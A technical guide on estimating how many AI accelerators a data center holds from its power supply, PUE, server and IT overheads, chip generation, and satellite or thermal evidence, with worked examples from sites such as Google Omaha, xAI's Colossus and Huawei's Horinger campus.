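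A site whose servers draw 100 MW and whose cooling and losses take another 20 MW has a PUE of 1.20. If the operator switches to warm-water cooling, the overhead might halve to 10 MW while the servers' draw rises to 107 MW. PUE would then fall 9%, to 1.09, but the site's total draw would fall only 2.5%, from 120 to 117 MW. The original 120 MW could therefore supply about 2.5% more chips. An analyst who used the new PUE with the old power per chip would overestimate the number of chips the site can run by 7%.

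### Half-empty sites

Some overhead barely depends on the number of servers. Transformers lose power whenever they are on, and pumps and ventilation fans often have a minimum speed. If a site designed for 100 MW of IT power has 5 MW of fixed overhead and another 0.1 MW for each megawatt of servers, its PUE is 1.15 when full. With only 20 MW of servers, the same site draws 27 MW and its PUE is 1.35.

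In 2011, Google said that new sites had high PUEs partly because they were not fully loaded, and also because they were still being commissioned and had not been tuned. New sites still seem to have higher PUEs. In the first quarter of 2026, two Google campuses with less than a year of data, in London and in Mesa, Arizona, had PUEs of 1.26 and 1.22, while the company's average was 1.08. Summer heat is unlikely to explain the difference so early in the year.

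An estimate of the maximum number of chips a site could run should use the PUE at full load. Applying a new site's high PUE to its full connection would understate its eventual capacity. In the example, dividing 115 MW by 1.35 gives 85 MW instead of 100 MW.

### Sites that plan for mild weather

Dividing facility power by peak PUE assumes that the operator installed only as many servers as the site can run on the hottest day. Ren and colleagues describe this as the common practice. They also describe an alternative that few operators use yet, which is to install as many servers as the site can run in winter and slow some of them down in summer. A 200 MW site with a PUE of 1.05 in winter and 1.35 at its peak could hold 190 MW of servers this way instead of 148 MW, almost 30% more.

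Water and batteries can narrow this gap without slowing the servers. Ren and colleagues simulated a site in Austin, Texas, with a peak IT load of 98.6 MW. On days above 35°C (95°F), dry cooling with compressors would raise peak demand to about 116 MW. In one of their cases, the site stays within a limit of 105 MW by spraying water to cool the incoming air and drawing on batteries. Dividing 105 MW by the peak PUE of 1.18 would give an estimate of 89 MW of IT power, about 10% too low. The batteries help only for a few hours before they need recharging, so water matters more during long hot spells.

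Peak PUE remains the best default, since most operators still size their sites for worst-case weather. But a site can hold more chips than peak PUE implies, so PUE in mild weather is safer for estimating an upper limit.

### Server fans and coolant pumps

PUE depends on what the operator counts as computing and what as cooling. The usual boundary is the output of the uninterruptible power supply. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026), a study that uses building-energy software, counts all power drawn beyond that point as IT power, including power for the fans inside air-cooled servers. The fans in the room's cooling units count as cooling, although they move the same air.

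Server fans use enough power to affect a chip estimate. Vertiv's *Understanding the limitations of PUE in evaluating liquid cooling efficiency* reports that switching from air cooling to extensive liquid cooling cut fan power by 80% and IT power by 7%, which implies fans had used almost 9% of IT power. Vertiv sells cooling equipment, but Patel and colleagues give a similar figure of about 10% of rack power.

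The saving can make PUE worse. If IT power falls from 100 to 93 MW and the other 20 MW stays the same, PUE rises from 1.20 to 1.22 although the site uses 7 MW less. Vertiv prefers total usage effectiveness (TUE), which divides the site's energy by the energy that reaches the computing components, excluding server fans and power supplies. Operators rarely publish TUE, so the practical remedy is to use a power-per-chip figure that matches the hall's type of cooling. Using an air-cooled server's power for a liquid-cooled hall would undercount its chips by about 7%.

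Coolant pumps are counted less consistently. Liquid-cooled halls use coolant distribution units, which pump liquid to the racks and pass its heat to the building's water. Facility and IT teams usually have to negotiate responsibility for these units project by project, according to Uptime Institute (2026). Suppose servers draw 100 MW, the pumps 2 MW and everything else 15 MW. PUE is 1.17 if the pumps count as cooling and 1.15 if they count as IT. Both are correct, but in the second case 2 MW of the 102 MW of IT power runs pumps instead of servers. Ignoring this overstates server power by about 2%, so correcting for it is seldom worth much effort.

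PUE also depends on where the operator starts measuring facility power. Since 2013 Google has counted losses in its substations and transformers as overhead, along with offices, cafeterias and gyms. Its average that year was 1.12, and it wrote that it could have reported 1.06 or less without them. A PUE that includes substation losses suits an estimate based on contracted demand, which also includes them. A PUE measured from the building will be slightly too low for that use.

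### Matching the overhead to the evidence

| Evidence | What it measures | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted demand, substation, main power plant | Facility power | Peak PUE |
| Backup generators for the whole site | Facility power, without losses in the main transformers | Peak PUE, or slightly less |
| Chillers and cooling towers | Cooling capacity | Cooling overhead |
| Yearly electricity use | Average facility power | Yearly PUE, to get average IT power |
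| Company's own figure for IT power | IT power | Nothing |

The cooling overhead is smaller than peak PUE because cooling capacity doesn't include most of the electricity that the cooling equipment uses. At an overhead of 1.1, chillers that can remove 110 MW of heat serve 100 MW of IT equipment. Dividing that result by a peak PUE of 1.2 lowers the estimate to 83 MW and makes the number of chips 17% too low. The second division subtracts cooling electricity that was mostly not in the figure, and it subtracts the heat from power supplies and lighting twice.

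The same mistake can happen even when an analyst adjusts for overhead only once. A company may announce "100 MW" and mean IT power, which is how data center landlords usually describe what they lease. An analyst who assumes the figure is facility power and divides by 1.4 would underestimate the number of chips by 29%. The price of a lease, the size of the substation or a sentence elsewhere in the announcement may show whether the figure is IT power or facility power.

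When a database's facility power figure was calculated from IT power, the analyst should use the IT figure directly, because the facility figure is not independent evidence of the site's power supply. For example, where Epoch AI has made this calculation, its default turns 100 MW of IT power at a Google site into 120 MW of facility power. Dividing that by Google's published power usage effectiveness of 1.09 would give 110 MW of IT power, 10% more than Epoch AI's original estimate.

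### Power that never reaches AI servers

On a campus that also runs ordinary cloud services, part of the IT power goes to servers without accelerators. A purpose-built training campus may devote nearly all its IT power to AI, and an older cloud campus very little. Gartner's (2026) forecast that AI-optimized servers will use 31% of all data center electricity worldwide in 2026 therefore doesn't help in sizing one site.

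It is better to estimate the AI share building by building. AI halls usually have denser cooling, and building permits or construction dates may also indicate a hall's purpose. If a campus has 160 MW of IT power in four equal halls and one serves ordinary cloud customers, 120 MW is left for AI. The IT overhead in the basic formula already allows for storage and ordinary processors that support the AI servers. Subtracting a building that holds only such equipment and then applying the IT overhead would therefore remove the same load twice.

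A mixed campus may also need two values of peak PUE. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* describes a large data center with dry coolers for its liquid-cooled AI servers and evaporatively assisted cooling for its other servers. If a 200 MW campus has 40 MW of cloud servers at a peak PUE of 1.35 and AI halls at 1.15, the cloud servers need 54 MW of facility power. That leaves 146 MW for the AI halls, enough for about 127 MW of IT equipment. Using a single PUE of 1.25 for the whole campus would give 120 MW for the AI halls' IT equipment.

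Offices rarely use enough power to matter at this scale. A large office building might draw 1 MW, or 0.5% of a 200 MW supply, and some operators already include office power in their PUE.

Capacity that an operator reserves or can't use is a larger loss. A rack with a 12 kW supply, the usual limit in older colocation buildings, can hold only one eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kW. The remaining 1.8 kW, or 15% of the rack's power, is idle unless the operator can move it elsewhere. A tenant may also lease 50 MW and install only 30 MW of servers, and the landlord can't give the other 20 MW to anyone else. Colocation sites account for more than half of US data center electricity, according to Ren and colleagues, so such leases are common.

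## From computing power to a number of chips: chip generation and server design

The last step is to divide the IT power available for AI by the IT power each installed chip needs. The power per chip ranges from under 1 kW for one of Amazon's chips to about 3.6 kW for Nvidia's newest, so misidentifying the chip can change the count by a factor of four. Varying the peak PUE across its plausible range, 1.1 to 1.4, changes the count by only about 27%.

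The divisor is the product of three numbers:

**IT power per chip = TDP × server overhead × IT overhead**

### An H100 server and a GB200 rack

Nvidia's manual for the DGX H100, a server with eight H100 chips, gives a maximum power of 10.2 kW. Each H100 has a TDP of 700 W, so the chips account for 5.6 kW. The server overhead is 10.2 divided by 5.6, or 1.82, and the server needs 1,275 W per chip. Epoch AI uses an IT overhead of 1.14 for all chips, which raises the IT power to about 1,450 W per H100.

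Two other figures in the manual could mislead an analyst. The server's six 3.3 kW power supplies total 19.8 kW, but two are spares and the other four can supply more than the server needs. The manual also lists a heat output of 38,557 Btu an hour, or 11.3 kW. A server can't give off more heat than the electricity it takes in, so this figure is probably left over from an earlier power rating. Using it instead of 10.2 kW would lower the chip count by about 10%.

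The GB200 NVL72 is a liquid-cooled rack that links 72 chips of Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. A data sheet from the server maker Supermicro lists 132 kW of power supplies and an operating power of 125 to 135 kW for the rack. At 132 kW, the rack needs 1,833 W per chip. Each chip has a TDP of 1,200 W in this design, so the server overhead is 1.53.

The same rack explains Epoch AI's IT overhead. In Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, a reference design for whole clusters, a block of eight GB200 racks requires 1.2 MW. The racks themselves account for 8 × 132 kW, or 1,056 kW, so the IT overhead is 1,200 / 1,056, or 1.14. Multiplying that by the server overhead of 1.53 gives 1.74, the combined factor that Epoch AI applies to the TDP of chips from other makers. Epoch AI cites the GB200 design as a basis for both overheads, so they may not be right for a Google or Huawei server.

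Google's servers may well have a different combined factor, since it varies even among Nvidia's own products. It is 2.08 for the H100 server and 1.56 for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. The factor fell partly because of changes in cooling. The H100 server is full of fans, whereas Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin* that liquid removes 85% of the heat in GB200 compute trays and all of it in Vera Rubin's, which have no fans. Using 1.74 for a Google server would overstate the number of chips by about 20% if the true factor were 2.08, and understate it by 10% if the true factor were 1.56.

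The IT overhead is less of a concern because two estimates of it agree to within 5%. Patel and colleagues allow 11,112 W of IT power for each 10,200 W H100 server, a ratio of 1.09, and Epoch AI's ratio is 1.14.

At a peak PUE of 1.2, an H100 needs roughly 1.7 kW of facility power. Scher and Thiergart allow 1.3 kW, which covers little more than the server, so dividing facility power by their figure overstates the number of H100s by about a third.

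### Chips and computing capacity per 100 MW

The table shows how many chips 100 MW of IT power can run at full rated power. The calculation uses an IT overhead of 1.14, or the combined factor of 1.74 where no server rating is available.

| Chip | IT power per chip | Chips per 100 MW | H100e per chip | H100e per 100 MW | Power rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.45 kW | 68,800 | 1 | 68,800 | Published, per server |
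| Nvidia B200 in a GB200 rack | 2.09 kW | 47,800 | 2.53 | 121,000 | Published, per rack |
| Nvidia Rubin in a Vera Rubin rack | 3.59 kW | 27,800 | 8.84 | 246,000 | Published, per rack |
| Google TPU v7 | 1.66 kW | 60,300 | 2.33 | 141,000 | Estimated |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.87 kW | 115,000 | 0.66 | 75,500 | Estimated |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.39 kW | 71,800 | 0.77 | 55,100 | Estimated |

The Rubin row uses Nvidia's figure of 227 kW per rack at the highest power setting. Blackwell chips in ordinary servers need about as much power as those in GB200 racks. In Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* for the B300, a later Blackwell chip, a rack of four eight-chip servers draws about 56 kW, or 1.75 kW per chip before the IT overhead.

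The last three rows rest on much weaker evidence. The table derives the TPU's power from Epoch AI's estimate of about 111,000 H100e for 79 MW at a Google building in Omaha. If the building holds only TPU v7s, that is about 47,600 chips, each with an implied TDP of roughly 950 W. For Trainium2 and the Ascend 910C, the table uses rough outside estimates of 500 W and 800 W. If Trainium2's TDP were 400 W, the same power would run 25% more chips, and at 600 W it would run 17% fewer.

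### Why a site can gain computing capacity and lose chips

Rubin needs about 2.5 times as much power per chip as the H100 and is almost nine times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. An operator that replaced the H100s in a 100 MW hall with Rubin chips would have 41,000 fewer chips but more than three times the computing capacity.

According to Chu and colleagues, Rubin, the latest generation, has 224 processing blocks instead of Blackwell's 160, each block does twice as much 8-bit work per clock cycle, and the clock runs 25% faster. Together these changes make Rubin 3.5 times as fast (1.4 × 2 × 1.25). Smaller transistors use less energy per operation, so the rack's power rises only by a factor of about 1.7. Operators have also been buying more chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months and attributes this growth to both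 more chips and better ones.

A newer chip doesn't always have more computing capacity per megawatt, however. According to Google Cloud, the TPU v7 has five times the peak computing capacity of the v6e and is twice as power efficient, which implies that it uses 2.5 times the power. But the fivefold figure compares the v7's speed in 8-bit arithmetic with the v6e's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. A group of 9,216 v7 chips performs 42.5 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per second, or 4.6 × 10¹⁵ per chip, which is five times the v6e's 16-bit speed. The v6e is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, the basis of the H100e, so the v7 has only 2.5 times its capacity by that measure. Because the v7 also uses 2.5 times the power, a megawatt of either chip provides about the same H100e.

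Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is slower than its predecessor, the 910C. Epoch AI puts the 950 at about half an H100, while the 910C comes to 0.77. The 950 has much smaller logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing), probably because the Chinese foundry expected to make most of them would produce too many defective large ones. An analyst who assumed that each generation of chip is faster than the last would overestimate the computing capacity of a Chinese data hall filled with 950s.

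### Google Omaha, building by building

Google's Omaha site makes the effect of chip generation easy to see, because Epoch AI gives every building the same 79 MW of IT power. Subtracting each total in its timeline from the next gives the capacity that each building adds:

| Building | Start of operation | H100e added | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
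| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 1,410 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 | 5,080 |

The site has an estimated 199,000 H100e on 237 MW of IT power today, and Epoch AI projects 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028. IT power would grow by two thirds and computing capacity by a factor of 4.5. Scaling today's capacity in proportion to power would give only 332,000 H100e in 2028.

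Most of the projected growth depends on chips that are not yet in service. If Buildings 4 and 5 had the same capacity per megawatt as Building 3, the site would reach about 421,000 H100e. The other 483,000, more than half of the projected total, comes from assuming better chips. Building 5 would need about twice the capacity per megawatt of Vera Rubin. That may be a reasonable extrapolation for 2028, but it is of little use for estimating how many chips Building 5 will hold, since the same computing capacity could come from many small chips or fewer large ones.

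### Inferring the chip from the owner's purchases

Epoch AI infers which chip a hall contains from the chips its owner was acquiring, assuming that chips enter service one quarter after they are sold. It assumes a mix of TPU v6e and v7 for a Google data center that opened in the first quarter of 2026, and Nvidia's B200 for a Microsoft data center in operation by the second quarter of 2025.

The purchase records are estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates each maker's output from financial reports, prices and press coverage, and its 90% confidence intervals typically extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI then divides the chips among owners. For Nvidia chips, it relies partly on Nvidia's statements about how much of its data center revenue comes from the largest cloud companies. An error in the total number of chips sold need not affect the choice of chip for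 one building, because that choice depends mostly on which chips the owner was receiving in a particular quarter.

Errors in timing matter more. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026, on expert advice, Epoch moved its date for the TPU v6e's first deliveries back to the third quarter of 2024. Omaha's Building 2 opened the following quarter, so assuming a one-quarter lag puts its chips at the changeover between generations. Chips may also wait longer than a quarter if a building is late.

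The chip count for Building 3 depends heavily on which TPU generation it uses. If its 79 MW ran only TPU v7s, it would hold about 47,600 chips. If it ran only v6es, which each use 40% as much power, it would hold about 119,000. Splitting the power evenly between the two would give about 83,000. Computing capacity, measured in H100e, is roughly the same in all three cases, so an analyst who assumed the wrong TPU generation could estimate it almost correctly but still get the number of chips wrong by a factor of 2.5.

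Large owners also buy from more than one maker. According to Epoch AI, Google held the most computing capacity of any owner at the end of 2025, mostly in TPUs. But a company's average mix doesn't show which chips are in a particular hall. Epoch AI's ownership data also leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. If Microsoft filled a hall with its own chips, someone using this method would mistake them for Nvidia's.

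When a data center has tenants, it is harder to know whose chip purchases to look up. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most developers of frontier AI models don't own the chips they use. The building may belong to a landlord, the chips to a cloud company and the models to a third firm. Only the chip owner's purchases are relevant, and the contracts that would identify the owner are often secret.

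After a refit, a building's opening date no longer indicates which chips it holds. If Google replaced the chips in Omaha's Building 1 with the kind in Building 3, the building would go from 40,000 to 111,000 H100e on the same 79 MW. If the new servers fit the existing power and cooling systems, satellite images might show no change. Purchase records would still show that Google had acquired new chips, but not where it had put them.

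Smuggled chips may not appear in anyone's purchase records. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a 90% range of 17,500 to 780,000. Its own estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of a single alleged scheme. A 100 MW hall in China could hold about 72,000 Huawei 910Cs, with 55,000 H100e of computing power, or about 48,000 smuggled Nvidia B200s, with 121,000 H100e. Photographs of the racks or a procurement document could show which chips are installed, but the owner's purchase history can't.

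### How circular reasoning gets in

Estimates of chip ownership and of how many chips a data center holds can depend on each other. Suppose an analyst uses a site's power to estimate that it holds 400,000 Trainium2 chips, then adds them to a record of Amazon's holdings. A colleague who later uses that record to check whether Amazon had enough Trainium2 chips to fill the site will find at least 400,000 listed, even if the estimate is wrong.

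Epoch AI acknowledges this risk. It estimates xAI's chip holdings from xAI's data centers, and Amazon's holdings partly from Amazon's data centers, so it uses only the independent parts of the ownership data when it infers the chips at a site. The error can be large. According to the *Changelog*, Epoch AI first estimated the total number of Trainium2 chips from the sites of Project Rainier, the group of data centers that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. The estimate fell from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million when Epoch AI switched to sales volumes disclosed by Amazon. The earlier figure could not have confirmed the size of those sites, because it was derived from them.

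The TPU v7 row in the table above has the same limitation. Its power rating comes from Epoch AI's Omaha estimate, so it can't be used to check that estimate.

### One chip or two

When a company announces a number of chips, it may be unclear what the company counted. According to Nvidia, a GB200 "superchip" is a module with one general-purpose processor and two Blackwell GPUs, so a GB200 NVL72 rack contains 36 superchips but 72 GPUs. Epoch AI finds that a phrase such as "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 GPUs. It could also mean 50,000 superchips, which would be 100,000 GPUs.

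Power can often resolve the ambiguity. Fifty thousand GPUs need about 105 MW of IT power and 100,000 need 209 MW. If permits and cooling equipment point to 120 MW, the announcement almost certainly counted GPUs.

Nvidia has also counted its Vera Rubin GPUs in two ways. At its 2025 developer conference, chief executive Jensen Huang counted each computing die (piece of silicon) as a GPU. A Rubin package contains two computing dies, so the rack became the NVL144. Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia went back to counting packages in December 2025 and renamed the same rack the NVL72. A mid-2025 plan for 144,000 Rubin GPUs may therefore mean 72,000 by the current count. Huawei's 910C also has two computing dies, so counting dies would double the number of chips.

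Performance figures can also be off by a factor of two because some include the speedup from sparsity. Nvidia's *DGX GB200* lists the rack's 8-bit performance as 720 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with sparsity and 360 × 10¹⁵ without it. The lower figure is the right one, and gives 5 × 10¹⁵ per chip, or 2.53 H100e. Nvidia's figure for Rubin, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, already excludes sparsity, so halving it would give 4.4 H100e per chip instead of 8.8.

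### How much power the servers draw

The calculations so far use rated power, which servers seldom reach in normal use. Nvidia describes TDP as a level for planning power and cooling, not as a prediction of what a workload will draw.

Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, recorded the power of H100 servers ten times a second at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado. Each server had four H100s and two general-purpose processors, with a combined rating of 3,520 W. In a stress test, the GPUs averaged 696 W at peak, close to their 700 W rating. When a server answered a steady stream of requests to a language model, its power leveled off at about 2.8 kW, or 80% of the rating. The combined power of sixteen servers training an image generator swung between about 12 and 48 kW, compared with a rating of 56 kW.

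The researchers then used these measurements to simulate whole data centers for a year. A 10 MW site running training and fine-tuning jobs peaked at about 7.3 MW, and a 1 MW inference site at 0.8 MW, even though every server was busy at times.

The training result probably understates the power a frontier training run would draw. The jobs used at most 64 GPUs, and the language-model job kept moving data between the GPUs and the servers' main memory, so the GPUs did less work during these transfers. Companies that train the largest models work hard to avoid such slowdowns. Vercellino and colleagues also cite an eight-chip H100 server that peaked at 8.4 kW while training, 18% below its 10.2 kW rating, and a study of cloud servers that found about 21% of headroom for inference but only about 3% for training, because thousands of chips reach their peaks together during training. Training power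 can therefore be anywhere from about 73% to 97% of the limit, depending on the job, and too few measurements of large runs have been published to narrow this range.

Rated power works for estimating the number of chips from a site's capacity, but an estimate from a meter reading requires measured power. If a site's IT equipment peaks at 80 MW, dividing by the rated 1.45 kW per chip gives 55,000 H100s. If the chips and their supporting equipment reach only 80% of their rating, there are about 69,000. Idle servers make the rated-power estimate even more of an undercount, since idle servers in the Colorado study used only 420 W, or 12% of their rating.

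Using measured power also changes the estimate for Colossus 1. At the full rated power of an H100 and a peak PUE of 1.2, the 220,000 GPUs reported there would need about 384 MW of facility power. That is well above both the 286 MW calculated from 1.3 kW per chip and the 300 MW the site gets from the grid. If the servers peak at 82% of their rating, as the eight-chip server that reached 8.4 kW did, and everything else scales with them, the site needs about 316 MW. The grid could then supply nearly all of the load, but the turbines would serve more for peak demand and less for backup than the earlier comparison suggested.

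### Fitting more chips under the same limit

An operator that knows its chips rarely need their full rated power can install more of them. The simplest way to do this is *power capping*, or setting a lower power limit on each chip. According to Chu and colleagues, operators can set a Rubin chip to any limit up to 2,300 W, and Nvidia offers two default settings, Max-P at 2,300 W and Max-Q at 1,800 W. Max-P raises the rack's power by 20% but its performance by much less. Several large cloud companies and AI labs already run their GPUs below full power for efficiency and because they are short of electricity.

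If Max-P is 227 kW per rack, Max-Q is about 189 kW, and 100 MW of IT power can run 33,400 Rubin chips at Max-Q instead of 27,800 at Max-P. The H100e total for the 33,400 chips would be somewhat too high, because H100e is based on each chip's peak speed and a power-capped chip runs slower.

With *oversubscription*, the operator goes further and installs more chips than the site could run at full power, relying on them not all peaking at once. Software monitors total power draw and lowers the power limits on some chips if the total gets too close to the site's maximum. Vercellino and colleagues cite one such system, POLCA, that let inference clusters hold about 30% more servers with little loss of speed.

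Nvidia now sells a version called MaxLPS, which it says can fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same site power. Its software measures the power each GPU and rack draws and moves unused power allocations to chips that can use them, while keeping the total within budget. The full gain also requires warm-water cooling at 45°C. Training leaves less unused power than inference, so a site that adds 40% more GPUs for inference may have to limit their power more tightly, or switch some off, to run a large training job.

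The effect on a chip estimate can be large. Nvidia advertises 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100 MW site with MaxLPS. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* offers 1,152 of these GPUs in a 5 MW unit, or about 23,000 per 100 MW. Supermicro's figure matches the basic formula for facility power without oversubscription, since 16 racks at 227 kW, multiplied by an IT overhead of 1.14 and a peak PUE of 1.2, come to almost exactly 5 MW. Nvidia's figure is 74% higher, more than the promised 40%, so its 100 MW probably refers to IT power or to a site with very little cooling overhead. If it refers to IT power, the formula gives 27,800 chips, and 40% more is about 39,000, close to Nvidia's figure.

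The same range applies when an analyst works from chips to power. Nvidia is helping to build a site in Japan with 27,500 Rubin GPUs. The GPUs would need about 99 MW of IT power at their full rating, but only 69 MW at the density Nvidia advertises. So a 69 MW supply would be a weak reason to doubt the announced number.

Capping can also distort an estimate based on cooling equipment. Nvidia advises operators to size the wiring and cooling at each rack for Max-P, so that any one rack can run at full power, but to size the building's main water loop for Max-Q. If the chillers and towers outside match the water loop, dividing their capacity by the Max-P power per chip would undercount the chips by about 17%. An analyst should look for signs of capping before treating a count based on rated power as an upper limit. These signs include an operator's statements about power management, or electrical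 capacity at the racks that is much greater than the site's cooling capacity. Without such evidence, the estimate for 100 MW of IT power is about 28,000 to 40,000 Rubin chips, with the upper end more likely at a site built for inference.

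## Telling installed and running chips from planned capacity

Converting megawatts to a number of chips assumes that the operator has filled the building with servers. Operators fill large sites in stages, so the equipment outside a building gives only an upper limit on the number of chips running inside. A new building may have enough power and cooling for tens of thousands of chips before any are running.

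### Cooling that arrives before the chips

SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 air-cooled chillers at xAI's second Memphis site by August 22, 2025, and put their capacity at roughly 200 MW, enough for about 110,000 chips in GB200 racks. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) confirms the number of chips, quoting SpaceX's S-1, the filing for its stock offering, which gives approximately 110,000 GB200 processors for the first cluster. But the cluster's gas turbines were still not fully connected on September 8, and Epoch AI dates its start to about October 19. The site was therefore probably running few or no chips for almost two months after the chillers were counted.

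Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a data center starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time for interior work, racks and networking. It allows more time if cooling or power equipment is still missing. This rule estimates when the first servers start running, and the last ones may start much later. Company announcements don't reliably show when the servers started running, because some companies call a site operational when it first draws power and others when a computing cluster comes online.

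Announcements can also overstate how much has been built. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures of its Ajman data center were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found from satellite images that the foundations were unfinished that month, and that what appeared to be the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had first promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, but in its April statement it gave December 2026 as the end of the first phase.

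The estimated capacity of Colossus 1 fell temporarily, although xAI may not have removed any chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) put the site at 340 MW of IT power in July 2025. By September, xAI had removed some air-cooled chillers and added large cooling towers, and a third substation looked complete but had no visible connection to the building. Epoch AI lowered its estimate to 268 MW, then restored it to 340 MW for November because the substation was due to start that fall. The Tennessee Valley Authority's board did not authorize the extra power until February 2026, so the November date may be too early.

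By February xAI had disconnected or removed all the air-cooled chillers. The chillers and towers visible together in October 2025 were therefore at least partly an old system and its replacement, so adding their capacities would overstate what the site can cool today.

### Signs that a building is running

Analysts usually start by checking whether a building's exterior is finished. Epoch AI looks for completed cooling equipment and generators and for an end to construction work. But construction nearby doesn't prove that a building is idle, since xAI was still building at Colossus 1 long after its first chips were running.

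Parked cars are weak evidence that chips are installed and running. According to the Federation's study, they show only that staff are probably on site, and the staff could be electricians finishing the building.

Moving fans are better evidence. Many imaging satellites record red, green and blue light a fraction of a second apart. A stationary object lines up in all three colors, but a turning fan blade moves slightly between them, which leaves colored fringes in the image. The fringes show that the cooling equipment has power and is switched on.

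The fringes don't show how hard the fans are working. A five-bladed fan looks the same after every fifth of a turn, so a slow fan and a much faster one can produce the same fringes. The number of moving fans is also a poor guide to the load, because an operator with a half-empty building has good reason to keep all its fans turning. Running them all at half speed takes about a quarter of the power of running half of them at full speed.

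White vapor above a cooling tower is evidence that the tower is giving off heat as well as moving air. The vapor becomes visible when the tower's warm, damp air meets colder air, so it depends on the weather as much as on the load. A tower at full load may produce no visible vapor on a hot, dry day, and a lightly loaded one may produce plenty on a freezing morning. Comparing two towers in the same image removes most of this problem because both are in the same weather.

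Moving fans, vapor and heat can all appear before any servers are installed. Engineers test new buildings with load banks, large electric heaters that draw power and warm the rooms as servers would. An analyst can't tell such a test from computing in a single image. If these signs appear in several images over some months, a test is a much less likely explanation.

Power plants need the same scrutiny, since a turbine on site may not be running. In late January 2026, the environmental news organization Floodlight used a thermal drone to show that xAI was running turbines at its plant in Southaven, Mississippi, which an ordinary photograph would not have shown (*We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules*).

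### What thermal satellites can measure

Thermal infrared cameras record the heat that surfaces radiate, by day or night. The sharpest commercial thermal satellite images have a resolution of about 3.5 meters. SatVu, which sells these images, says on its page *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that they can show when a data center starts operating, whether only part of it is running, and which units in a substation are under load. Its example is a bitcoin mining site in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu launched its second satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026.

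At 3.5 meters per pixel, a data hall 200 meters long spans 57 pixels, enough to tell a warm end from a cold one. An 8-meter transformer spans just over two pixels, so neighboring transformers may be distinguishable if there is space between them. A 5.5-meter cooling tower fan is about a pixel and a half across, and a chiller 2.5 meters wide is narrower than one pixel. So the images can show which block of cooling equipment is warm, but seldom which machine is.

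Thermal images are much less useful for measuring megawatts. SatVu gives no conversion from temperature to power, and the Federation leaves thermal imagery to future research. Epoch AI uses thermal images from drones to date the start of operation and identify equipment. Calibrating temperature against power would require repeated images of a site whose metered load is known.

Such a calibration would be difficult because almost none of the heat leaves as radiation. Suppose 80 chillers together remove 102 MW of heat, cover 2,400 square meters, and are 10°C warmer than their surroundings. They radiate about 60 watts more per square meter than the ground nearby, or 0.14 MW in all. The other 99.9% of the heat leaves in moving air, which a thermal camera barely detects. If the fans run faster, more heat leaves, but the metal may get cooler. Cooling towers are even harder to calibrate because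 most of their heat leaves as water vapor. On a hot, dry day, the air leaving a heavily loaded tower can be cooler than the air around it.

An analyst can't calculate a data center's power use from the warming of the nearby air alone, without also knowing the wind speed and the width and height of the warm layer. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* describes a study by Arizona State University that found that air downwind of data centers near Phoenix was on average 0.7 to 0.9°C warmer than air upwind. For comparison, 100 MW of heat would warm about 109,000 cubic meters of air a second by 0.8°C.

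Thermal images are most useful for comparing identical equipment on one site. If half the rows of chillers are cold on several hot nights, those chillers are probably spares or serve rooms with no servers yet, so the analyst can lower the upper limit on the number of chips.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Analysts can combine these signs where there are few public filings, as at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the North zone because it has far fewer cooling towers than the others, too few for modern AI servers. The cooling equipment there had not changed for at least six months, so the zone was probably not just awaiting delivery of more.

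The West and South zones have four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives the evidence that each one is running:

| Building | Operational by | Evidence | IT power added | H100e added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 11, 2025 | Finished structure, moving fans | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 | May 12, 2026 | Finished structure, moving fans, parked cars | 45 MW | 22,000 |
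| 5 | August 18, 2026 | Finished structure, moving fans | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | December 22, 2026 (estimate) | Local government notice of completion, plus three months | 46 MW | 23,000 |

The dates in the first three rows are when the images were taken, so each building may have started operating weeks or months earlier. For instance, Building 1 was structurally complete by February 2025 and could have started at any time between then and June.

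In an image from March 5, 2026, vapor was visible above some of Building 1's towers but not above Building 4's, and a crane still stood over Building 4. Epoch AI concluded that Building 4 was not yet operating at full capacity. It changed its judgment in May, when the fans were moving and cars stood between the building and its generators.

The first three buildings add up to 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e. Almost half of that comes from Building 5, which still had outside work under way in May. If the fans moving there in August were part of a test, the site had only 87 MW and 41,000 H100e then. Epoch AI's reading is reasonable, because the image came about three months after the building was almost complete, the same interval Epoch AI allows for fitting out Building 2. Another image showing vapor or moving fans would make that reading much stronger.

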